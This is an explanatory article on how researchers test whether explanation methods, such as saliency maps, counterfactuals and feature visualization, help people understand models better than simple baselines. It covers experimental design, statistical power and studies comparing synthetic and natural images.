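# Do sophisticated explanation methods help people understand a model better than simple baselines?

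## Explanations, baselines and the question between them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning concerned with showing people how a model arrives at its outputs. Many modern models are hard to understand without such help. A neural network, for example, computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic on numbers learned in training, and nobody can read those numbers as rules. Researchers have therefore devised explanation methods, which produce something meant to show a person why or how a model gives its outputs, such as a heatmap, a list of weights, an altered picture or a paragraph of prose. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behavior in terms a human can understand.

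Testing whether an explanation method helps people understand a model requires an experiment that compares it with a simpler alternative. People can always try something simple, such as looking through examples next to the model's outputs, so an elaborate method is worth the extra effort only if it helps them understand the model better than that would. Researchers call the simpler alternative the baseline, and the group or phase in which participants get it the control condition.

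### A classifier, its score and its units

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) on computer-drawn pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. They differ in the position of one pair of legs, which sits inward, toward the middle of the body, in a Peeky and outward in a Stretchy.

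For every picture, the network computes a single number, the logit. Its sign gives the class, Peeky or Stretchy, and its distance from zero shows how strongly the network favors that class. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 corresponds to 50 percent and a logit of 3 to about 95 percent.

The network classifies 96.7 percent of new pictures correctly, using color as well as the position of the legs. It learned to use color because the researchers had made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue where the position of the legs was ambiguous. A reader cannot tell this from its success rate. Understanding the classifier includes knowing that color pushes the logit in a consistent direction and that the background does not.

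This network has 641 layers between the picture and the logit, and each layer passes a set of numbers to the next. A unit is one neuron or channel in a layer. A channel is a detector that the network applies at every position in the image. A unit's activation is a number that rises when the input contains what the unit responds to. For example, one unit might have a high activation for round red blocks and a low one for everything else. Some methods explain the logit of a particular picture, and others explain a single unit.

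### Families of explanation

A feature attribution is any method that gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the model's output. A saliency map displays these numbers as a heatmap over the input. On a picture of a Stretchy, for example, it might highlight the outer legs.

Feature visualization is a method for explaining individual units. A program adjusts the pixels of a synthetic image step by step until the image activates the unit as strongly as possible, and a person then tries to recognize what the unit responds to.

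A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that shows what would alter the model's output. For a Peeky, it could be a strip of pictures in which the legs move outward and the color changes from blue to red as the logit crosses zero.

Concept-based methods explain a model's output in terms of properties, or concepts, such as a zebra's stripes. Either researchers name the concepts or an algorithm finds them. The methods represent each concept as a direction in a layer's activation space and measure how far an image's activations point in that direction.

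Prototypes are typical cases, or parts of cases, that a model compares with a new input. For example, a prototype explanation might say that the network classifies an animal as a Peeky because it resembles an earlier Peeky.

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, makes many altered copies of the input, records the complicated model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The user then sees a short list of features with their weights.

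A language model can also explain its own answer when a user asks for reasons. The same network generates those reasons, and nothing in the procedure ensures that they reflect the computation that produced the answer.

The boundaries between these families are loose. Nauta and colleagues do not count counterfactuals as a separate type, since a heatmap, a rule or a sentence can each answer a what-if question. Every family also faces the problem of correctness, which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model. An explanation can be plausible without being correct. Nauta and colleagues cite work in which saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without reference to any classifier. A correct explanation can also look wrong if the network has learned something absurd, and the viewer cannot tell by looking whether the fault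 lies with the network or with the explanation method.

### Kinds of baseline

The most common control condition is no explanation. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, found it in most of the study designs they reviewed. Some researchers removed the explanation from the interface. If participants with the explanation do better, the researchers can conclude that it helps more than no explanation.

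That claim is weaker than it sounds, because people usually see explanations together with examples of the model's outputs. Suppose one group studies fifty counterfactual strips of Peekies and Stretchies while the other reads a description of the classifier. The first group may discover the role of color because of the counterfactuals, or merely because it has seen many animals together with the network's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, separated the two possibilities by giving people the same examples twice, first without explanations and then with them. They wrote that no earlier evaluation had included this control.

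Sixt and colleagues made the unexplained examples even more informative by arranging them in a grid by logit, from "very certain" Peekies at one edge through an "unsure" column to "very certain" Stretchies at the other. Anyone who can run the model can make such a grid, and a viewer has a fair chance of noticing that one edge is bluer. Sixt and colleagues chose this baseline because it resembles what people already do. By looking at the results, without an explanation method, users discovered that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm favored white people over people of color. Researchers have to beat a baseline like this grid to show that a method is better than a simple alternative.

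The equivalent of the sorted grid for a unit is a set of natural exemplars, which are real images from a dataset that strongly activate the unit. A program can find them by running the dataset through the network and keeping the images with the highest activations. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) already described examples as a strong baseline, citing an experiment on natural images by Judy Borowski and colleagues.

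Sham explanations, also called placebos, look like explanations but carry no information about the model. They control for whatever effect an explanation has merely by appearing. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people complied more readily with a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. In a chess-teaching experiment reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), the sham message for one puzzle was "This move is the most advantageous," and the informative one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers consider "no explanation" too weak a control because, they argue, almost any coherent message will please users more than silence. But in their own experiment, participants who received sham messages were no more satisfied than those who received none.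 The researchers suspect that the messages annoyed people, since most of the screen blurred each time one appeared.

A sham explanation is not always harder to beat than no explanation. In the chess experiment, informative messages led to better test scores than sham messages, but not to significantly better scores than no messages. In a follow-up reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people learned to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits. Informative explanations clearly reduced errors compared with sham ones (p = 0.0025), but the evidence was weaker when they were compared with no explanation (p = 0.07). On a second measure, the bonus participants earned for accuracy, the informative group did better than both other groups. The sham group did slightly worse than the group with no explanations on both errors and chess scores. That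 difference could be due to chance, but the sham messages may also have distracted people, which would make the informative ones look more helpful by comparison. The researchers wrote all these explanations by hand, so the experiments can inform the choice of control but don't test any automatic explanation method.

Many studies use an older explanation method as the baseline. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, points out that comparing explanation methods only with each other always produces a winner but doesn't show whether the winner helps at all. For example, some studies test whether people learn more from a saliency map than from the bare image, while others use saliency maps as the baseline for testing prototypes or concepts. If saliency maps add nothing to the bare image, outperforming them is only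 a small achievement.

### Why the question arose

By about 2020, researchers were introducing more and more explanation methods but had tested few of them this way. Nauta and colleagues found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing. Only 22 percent included a study with users, and that share stayed near one in five as the number of papers grew.

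Schuessler and colleagues noticed that many of the existing user studies showed only that a method was feasible and did not compare it with a baseline. Several experiments published in 2020 had also raised doubts about whether explanations helped people understand models, recognize their errors or decide when to trust them.

A later count found a far lower share. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database of publications, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, and could confirm a human study in 128 of them, or 0.7 percent. That figure is probably too low, because the search picked up a human study only if the title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation". Nauta and colleagues read the papers themselves, so the two percentages do not show a decline. Suh and colleagues also found that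 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and that some asked participants to choose between the new explanation and one with grammatical errors or logical flaws.

### Understanding, trust, satisfaction and joint performance

Even a study with a good baseline may measure something other than understanding, such as people's feeling that they understand. People understand a model to the extent that they know what it does and what it relies on. Researchers can test this, for example by asking them to predict the model's output or say whether color matters to it. Rong and colleagues found that explanations tend to make people feel they understand a model better, but have mixed effects on tested understanding. They cite an experiment in which people rated their understanding lower after they had to apply it.

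Greater trust in a model does not prove greater understanding of it, since a person who correctly understands a bad model should trust it less. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, however, participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, the behavior of following a model's advice, which also depends on factors such as time pressure and self-confidence.

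Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure and perhaps the most misleading. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions of the model's behavior, though their data were too sparse to rule out a link. In the Social Security experiment, participants rated sham and informative explanations as equally satisfying, even though they learned more from the informative ones.

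A simulation without human participants produced a similar split between confidence and accuracy. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave two language models, standing in for human readers, fluent written explanations of another model's energy forecasts. The explanations raised the two models' stated confidence but did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. Based on a sham-text control, Lukassen and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content. The study did not test whether people would respond the same way.

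Joint task performance is how well a person decides with the model's help, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis after seeing a model's suggestion. A doctor can score well by copying an accurate model without understanding how it works. Rong and colleagues mention one study in which showing people the model's predictions improved their decisions, but adding explanations made no significant difference. That result may be enough for a hospital that cares only about correct diagnoses, but it does not help an auditor who needs to find out whether the model relies on something it should ignore.

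## How studies measure a person's understanding of a model

To test whether people understand a model, researchers need questions with right and wrong answers. Many of the human studies that Suh and colleagues found had no such questions and only asked participants whether they thought an explanation was explainable, yes or no. A better test is to run the model, record what it does, and check whether the participant expected that. Four tasks of this kind recur in the comparisons between explanation methods and baselines.

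### The four tasks

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on a new input. Hase and Bansal ran this test in four phases, using one model that labels film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Participants first studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs. Then, without looking back, they predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then they predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the model's output, even where the model was wrong.

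In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output after the input changes. For example, Hase and Bansal's model rated the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants had to predict its output for "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." The model rated this one positive too. In the first round, participants saw the original review, its true label and the model's output. In the second, they also saw an explanation of that output.

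In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used the same two rounds to test explanations written by a large language model (LLM), which they presented to participants as a robot. Participants saw a yes/no question, the robot's answer and a follow-up question. In one of the paper's examples, the first question is whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up is whether it could outrun a sports car. The researchers told participants to predict the robot's answer to the follow-up rather than give their own.

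The result depends heavily on how researchers change the input. Without explanations, Hong and Roth's participants correctly predicted the model's answer 82 percent of the time when the follow-up question only swapped a word such as "all" for "some", but 36 percent of the time when it reversed an assumption in the question. If the follow-up is nearly a paraphrase, people do well by assuming the answer stays the same, and an explanation can add little. Hase and Bansal chose changes that altered the output half the time, so that this strategy would not work.

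Changing the input too much creates a different problem. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) discuss an example from earlier work in which a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier. The follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't give. In their own tests, which use language models in place of human participants, Mayne and colleagues mostly paired real records that differ in at most two features.

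The third task concerns a single unit inside a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw reference images at the sides of the screen, typically nine that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least. They had to choose which of two new photographs in the center also strongly activates the unit. They answered by clicking a confidence rating from 1 to 3 next to their choice, and then learned which photograph was correct. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. The researchers also included catch trials, in which one of the two photographs was a copy of a reference image, to check whether participants were paying attention.

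Borowski and colleagues chose the two photographs so that one activates the unit very strongly and the other very weakly, to measure the best performance the reference images allow. High accuracy on this task therefore does not show that people could rank two photographs with similar activations.

In bias discovery, participants say which attributes of the input the model relies on. Sixt and colleagues showed each participant 50 pictures of Peekies and Stretchies in one of three formats: the sorted grid, counterfactual strips or concepts. Participants then rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system: leg position, block shape, background, and the animal's color and posture. They justified each answer in writing and earned a £0.40 bonus for each correct one.

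Sixt and colleagues determined the correct answers by changing one attribute at a time and recording how the logit changed. This method requires images that researchers can generate to order, and they must still judge which attributes count as relevant. Changing the shape of the blocks flipped the predicted class in 3.9 percent of cases, and changing the bend of the body did so in 3.6 percent. The researchers counted only shape as relevant, because it moved the logit in a fairly consistent direction while bend moved it at random. Three of the five attributes were relevant, so a participant who called every attribute relevant would score 60 percent.

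### Measuring the gain

Simulatability gain is the improvement in people's accuracy when they have the explanation:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Mayne and colleagues divide this by the largest improvement that was still possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose people predict 70 of 100 outputs correctly without an explanation and 76 with one, a gain of 6 percentage points. The explanation removed 6 of their 30 errors, so the normalized gain is 6/30, or 0.20. If they had gone from 90 to 96, also a gain of 6 points, the normalized gain would be 6/10, or 0.60. A normalized gain of 1 means that people predict perfectly with the explanation, 0 means that it doesn't help, and a negative value means that they predict less accurately with it. In Hong and Roth's study, people's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent,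 a gain of 2 points and a normalized gain of about 0.05.

Normalizing makes easy and hard tests more comparable, but Mayne and colleagues warn that the result becomes unstable when few errors remain. A chance fluctuation of 2 points in accuracy with the explanation moves the normalized gain by 0.04 if accuracy without the explanation is 50 percent, but by 0.20 if it is 90 percent. The scale is also lopsided, because the gain cannot exceed 1, but a fall in accuracy from 90 to 70 percent gives −2.

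### Four rules for isolating the effect of an explanation

Both formulas assume that the two conditions differ only in the explanation. Hase and Bansal set out four design rules to ensure this and to stop people from scoring well without understanding the model. Breaking any of them can make an explanation method look better than it is.

The first rule is to test people on items whose explanations they have not seen. LIME, for example, displays an estimate of the model's output next to its list of weights. Anyone who sees that display for a test item can read off the answer and score well without learning anything that applies to other inputs. Hase and Bansal identified three earlier studies that tested people on the same items they had seen explained.

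Explanations can also leak answers in less obvious ways. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models as simulated participants and hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_1". Text that only revealed the name behind each label, given in place of an explanation, scored higher than every concept-based explanation method tested.

The second rule is to show participants in the control condition the same examples without explanations, so that what people learn from the examples alone isn't attributed to the explanation method.

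The third is to balance the test items by whether the model is correct. Hase and Bansal's income model was right about 83 percent of the time, so on an ordinary sample of test items, a participant who always knew the true income bracket would predict the model's output with about 83 percent accuracy. An explanation that taught participants which jobs pay well would raise their scores even if it revealed nothing about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so the model was wrong on half the items and a person who always gave the true answer would score 50 percent.

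A balanced test, in which half the items are model errors, does not show how well people would predict the model in everyday use. Balancing may also fail to block the shortcut completely. On several balanced datasets, the simulated participants of Poché and colleagues scored above 70 percent when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. A score of 70 percent requires matching at least 40 percent of the model's errors, which they could presumably do because some texts mislead different models in the same way. People may share some of a model's mistakes too, so researchers still need to measure accuracy without explanations instead of assuming that it is 50 percent.

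The fourth rule is to require an answer on every item. This matters most for methods such as Anchor, which explains an output with an if-then rule that may cover few inputs. Suppose a rule applies to 10 of 100 test items, and participants get 95 percent of those right. The method scores 95 percent if they may skip the other 90 items, but about 55 percent if they have to guess on them. The lower score is a fairer measure of how much of the model they can predict. According to Hase and Bansal, the 2018 study that introduced Anchor neither balanced its items nor required an answer to each one.

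A test can follow these rules and still be too hard. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts during training and watch the model's outputs and explanations change. They still predicted its outputs on new texts only slightly better than chance, and explanations made no detectable difference. That result counts against the explanations, but when nearly everyone is close to guessing, a test also can't easily distinguish a weak method from a slightly better one.

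### Practice effects and separate groups

Hase and Bansal's two rounds are a before-and-after design, in which each participant serves as their own control. People vary a great deal in how well they predict a model, and this design removes much of that variation from the comparison.

The drawback is that the second round always comes later, so practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations, and fatigue can hide a real benefit. By the second round of forward simulation in Hase and Bansal's study, participants had studied the 16 examples twice and attempted the test items once. Some said that they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, so a second look might have helped them even without explanations. Hase and Bansal nevertheless wrote that any improvement in the second round was attributable only to the explanations. *Explained anomaly detection in text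 reviews* (2023) reuses their four phases and repeats the claim.

Practice probably didn't help much in this study. All five explanation methods were tested with the same two rounds, and several produced almost no improvement. Hase and Bansal also checked for regression to the mean, the tendency of a group that does badly by chance to do better next time. The largest improvements came from groups whose first scores were above average or very close to it, so regression to the mean cannot explain them.

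A more direct solution is to add a group that takes both rounds without seeing any explanations. If that group improves from 62 to 67 percent while the group with explanations improves from 62 to 70, the explanations account for 3 of the 8 points. Shymanski and colleagues could make this comparison in their Social Security experiment because they recorded errors during practice and testing for all three groups. The group with informative explanations improved most and the group with sham explanations least. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) tracks accuracy from trial to trial in a control group and several explanation groups, which also shows how much people learn from practice alone.

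In a between-participant design, each person sees only one condition. Practice with one condition therefore cannot improve someone's performance in another, but differences between people add noise, so the study needs more participants. Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to the grid, the counterfactuals or the concepts, and registered their hypotheses and main statistical tests before collecting data.

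Excluding participants after assigning them to groups can also make the groups less comparable. Sixt and colleagues dropped people whose written answers showed that they had copied text or seriously misunderstood the instructions. This removed 9 of 80 people from the baseline group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If the harder formats confused more people, the exclusions left those formats with more capable participants and made them look better.

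Borowski and colleagues had every participant use both synthetic and natural reference images, and alternated which kind came first, so any practice effect would help both kinds about equally. Alternating the order works less well for comparing an explanation with no explanation of the same model, because people who learn from the explanation that color matters will still know it in the second round.

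### How many answers a study needs

Even a well-designed study can miss a real benefit if it is too small. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄. The number of independent answers needed in each condition is:

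n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power. Suppose people predict 70 percent of outputs correctly without an explanation, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 75 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Then z₁ is 1.96, z₂ is 0.842 and p̄ is 0.725. The formula gives (1.238 + 0.531)² / 0.0025, or about 1,250 answers per condition. Detecting a rise to 72.5 percent would take about 5,100, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

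Answers from one person are not independent, since someone who has misunderstood the model will tend to get many items wrong. If each person gives 32 answers, a study therefore needs more than 39 people per condition to match 1,250 independent answers. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a methods article about students taught in groups, gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample size by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how strongly answers from the same person resemble each other. The article puts most values of ρ between 0 and 0.20. The study needs about 3,200 answers per condition (100 people) if ρ is 0.05, and 9,000 (about 280 people) if it is 0.20. These figures are for separate groups, and a before-and-after design often needs fewer people.

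The number of test items matters too, because an explanation may happen to suit the few that researchers chose. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments in psychology, for example 40 people responding to 40 items each. That number does not apply directly to tests of understanding, which measure accuracy instead of speed, but these tests also need enough people and items. Hase and Bansal repeatedly resampled both their participants and their test items to account for variation in each. With roughly 180 to 320 responses for each method in each comparison, their 95 percent confidence intervals extended about 8 to 13 points on either side of the estimate, so a true gain of 5 points could easily go undetected.

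*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviews 220 papers with user studies, most of which do not explain how they chose their sample size. Hong and Roth acknowledge that with 28 participants, their study had limited power to detect small effects. They observed a gain of 2 points. By the formula above, reliably detecting a gain that small would take about 9,200 independent answers per condition.

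### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

When a small study finds no significant advantage for an elaborate explanation method over a baseline, the result is easy to misread. There may be no meaningful difference between the two, or the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, 2026).

In the study by Sixt and colleagues, for example, participants with the sorted grid answered 80.8 percent of the questions correctly and those with counterfactuals 84.5 percent, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.441). Treating every answer as independent gives a rough 90 percent confidence interval from a 1-point advantage for the grid to an 8.5-point advantage for the counterfactuals. The true interval is probably wider, because each person gave five answers. The data are therefore compatible both with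 no difference and with a benefit that many users would want.

To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) calls the smallest effect size of interest. For an explanation method, this could be the smallest gain that would justify the extra work of producing the explanations. Suppose they choose 5 points. They then test the hypothesis that the elaborate method is better by at least 5 points and the hypothesis that it is worse by at least 5 points. If they reject both at the 5 percent level, they can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. Equivalently, the whole 90 percent confidence interval must lie between −5 and +5. The rough interval for the grid and the counterfactuals extends to 8.5, so it doesn't show that the two are practically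 equal.

Researchers should justify the equivalence limits and fix them before seeing the data, because almost any two methods will count as equivalent if the limits are wide enough. Showing equivalence also takes a large sample. If people's true accuracy is 70 percent with both methods, a study needs about 1,440 independent answers per condition to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the two accuracies are within 5 percentage points.

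## Synthetic images against real ones for showing what excites a unit

Borowski and colleagues found that natural exemplars, the simple baseline, worked better than feature visualization, and the difference was large enough to detect with ten participants. The feature visualizations were synthetic images made by activation maximization, an algorithm that Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009.

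### How a program builds an image that excites a unit

Let f(x) be the activation of a unit when the network processes image x. The program looks for the image with the highest activation:

x* = arg max f(x)

It can't try every possible image, so it starts with random noise and improves it in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how much the activation would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. It then moves every pixel in the direction that raises the activation:

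x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

The learning rate η sets the step size. If the unit is a channel, f(x) is usually its average activation across all positions in the image. According to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), the procedure generally finds only a local maximum. No small change to the final image would increase the unit's activation, but a very different image might.

Plain gradient ascent tends to produce pictures that look like noise, so researchers add regularization to make them more legible. The program can shift or rotate the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. It can also penalize large differences between neighboring pixels, which smooths the picture. One example in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) used 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.4, with random shifts of 26 pixels and smoothing every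 fourth step.

Regularization makes the images easier to read, but it also lets people's ideas of what a picture should look like influence the result, so a clear image may owe some of its clarity to the regularization instead of the unit. It also doesn't always succeed. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), who introduce a newer method in *VITAL*, complain that existing methods often yield unrecognizable images full of repetitive patterns.

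Some units respond to several unrelated things, and a program that makes nine images for such a unit may produce nine versions of the same image. To prevent this, researchers add a diversity term that rewards differences between the images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, set the term's strength separately for each unit, searching for the largest value at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as every photograph in the dataset. Each round of image generation took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics processor.

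Finding real images that excite a unit is much simpler than making synthetic ones, because a single pass through the dataset finds them for every unit in the network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that finding real images for nine networks used about 9 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while making synthetic images for 100 units in each of seven networks used about 600.

Synthetic images could be worth the extra effort because features rarely appear alone in photographs. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that excite it most will usually show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether it responds to the feathers, the beaks or the sky behind them. A synthetic image should in principle contain only what raises the unit's activation. Chris Olah and colleagues, who published the most widely used version of the method in 2017, argued that optimization separates the causes of a unit's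 behavior from things that merely occur with them.

### The first test with people

Borowski and colleagues tested Olah's method on Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. This choice favored the synthetic images, because researchers had tuned the method mainly on that network. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and the natural exemplars came from 50,000 ImageNet photographs set aside for testing.

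The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with this type of network. For each of 45 units, they chose which of two new photographs strongly activates the unit. They did this with synthetic reference images, with natural ones and with none. Each condition had different photographs to choose between but the same units, so neither kind of reference was tested on easier units.

Without reference images, participants were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They were correct 82 ± 4 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 ± 2 percent with natural ones (margins are two standard errors). Synthetic images therefore helped a great deal, but switching to natural images removed 10 of the remaining 18 errors per 100 answers, a normalized gain of about 0.56. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images and chose the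 highest confidence rating much more often.

The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people, and covered 80 units. It varied how many reference images people saw:

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with natural images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | about 65% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

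Natural images did better in both of these formats and in the two intermediate ones, and adding more images helped more when they were natural. With all 18 references, the gap was 19 points, compared with 10 in the first experiment, which suggests that its size depends considerably on which units and people are sampled.

Experts did not do significantly better than lay people (p = 0.44), though the groups were so small that the test could have missed a moderate difference. Both groups did better with natural images than with synthetic ones. Lay participants received a simplified explanation of the task, which described the strongly activating images as a computer program's "favorite images."

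Papers on feature visualization usually show units that researchers picked because their images look meaningful. To test whether this is misleading, Borowski and colleagues included nine hand-picked units in the first experiment alongside 36 random ones. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, but an analysis combining the two found a small effect (p = 0.035). Even on the hand-picked units, people did better with natural images than with synthetic ones, so an unlucky choice of units does not explain the advantage of natural images.

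Results for some units differed from the averages. For one unit, nine of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images but only four did with natural ones, and for another unit these numbers were reversed. Ten answers per unit are too few to establish which method suits which unit. The easiest units seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, while the hard ones often had reference images with little visibly in common. Participants also disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

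### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

To test whether the result applied to other networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with nine image classifiers, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million learned parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two had trained on 400 million images and the other seven on about one million. The researchers recruited more than 1,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units. The main analysis used the 76,000 responses that passed the quality checks.

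People scored around 80 percent correct with natural exemplars on each of the nine networks. The researchers tested synthetic images on only seven of them, because they knew of no sound way to produce such images for the two vision transformers, a newer type of network. Natural exemplars helped people more than synthetic images did on all seven.

One of the seven was a ResNet-50 network trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to an image. Activation maximization can exploit a network's sensitivity to such changes and produce patterns that mean nothing to people, so researchers had expected clearer synthetic images from a network trained this way. People scored substantially higher with its synthetic images than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but they still scored far higher with natural exemplars.

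Each participant saw only one kind of reference image, and the researchers excluded people who needed too many attempts at the practice trials. If practice was harder with synthetic images, the exclusions would have left more capable people in that group and made synthetic images look better than they are. The exclusions therefore probably did not create the advantage of natural images.

People who used natural exemplars were correct more often when they felt sure, and this held for almost all of the seven networks. With synthetic images, it held for at most two.

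All of these scores come from the easy version of the task, which uses photographs from the two extremes of a unit's activation range. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by choosing less extreme photographs, at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile, while keeping the reference images the same.

A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99 percent of the dataset does, but in a dataset of about 1.28 million photographs, some 12,800 others activate it even more. The natural references came from roughly the top 180. When the test used photographs at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with natural exemplars and almost to chance with synthetic images. The researchers did not test synthetic images at the two harder levels. With natural exemplars, accuracy kept falling at those levels, and the units that people found easy at first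 did not reliably stay easy.

The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else slightly lower, because the reference images would then show the wrong thing. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the distribution of activations is smooth and has a single peak, with no separate one at the top. They show this for 15 units of GoogLeNet, which is not one of the two networks in the harder test. A smooth distribution could also contain responses to a mixture of different things, so their evidence weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. Either way, people who have seen a unit's most extreme images know little about how it responds to more ordinary ones.

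### Does the task favor real photographs?

Participants choose between real photographs, and the natural exemplars are also real photographs, so people may do better with these exemplars only because they can match one photograph to another. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues describe the task as choosing which of the two central images is more similar to the strongly activating references.

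Software can do part of this task just by measuring how alike two images look. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaced the human participants with such a program, and for the early layers of a ResNet-50, its results matched people's on which units were predictable. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, likewise found that an automated score correlated well with the human results. Neither study shows how people solve the task.

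When the references are real photographs, only shared content can help people choose between the two test photographs, because both look photographic. For example, the references and one of the two photographs may show birds. But shared content can lead people to the correct answer for the wrong reason. Someone who sees nine birds may conclude that the feather unit responds to birds, and will be right whenever the strongly activating photograph shows a bird. The task would reveal the mistake only if it included, say, a feather hat or a bird with its feathers hidden.

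Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images, so a test should measure that. They add that supporters of feature visualization see an advantage in not being limited to real photographs, because synthetic images supposedly show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, that precision should have helped people choose between the photographs.

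This is a good defense of the task as a test of prediction, since someone who wants to know which photographs will excite a unit should look at other photographs that do. It is weaker if the goal is to learn which part of the photograph matters, because the two-image choice does not test that. In 2021, some of the same researchers studied this question with partly covered images.

People can also find the right answer by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the two photographs shows corn, people can choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit, but kept the weakly activating ones. Chance was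 50 percent, but people scored 60.0 percent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer.

Elimination distorts comparisons between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83 percent for the ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the transformer, but the transformer is 27 points above its new baseline and the ResNet-50 only 23, which reverses their order. Elimination doesn't explain why natural images beat synthetic ones, because natural images were also ahead in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues when participants saw no weakly activating references.

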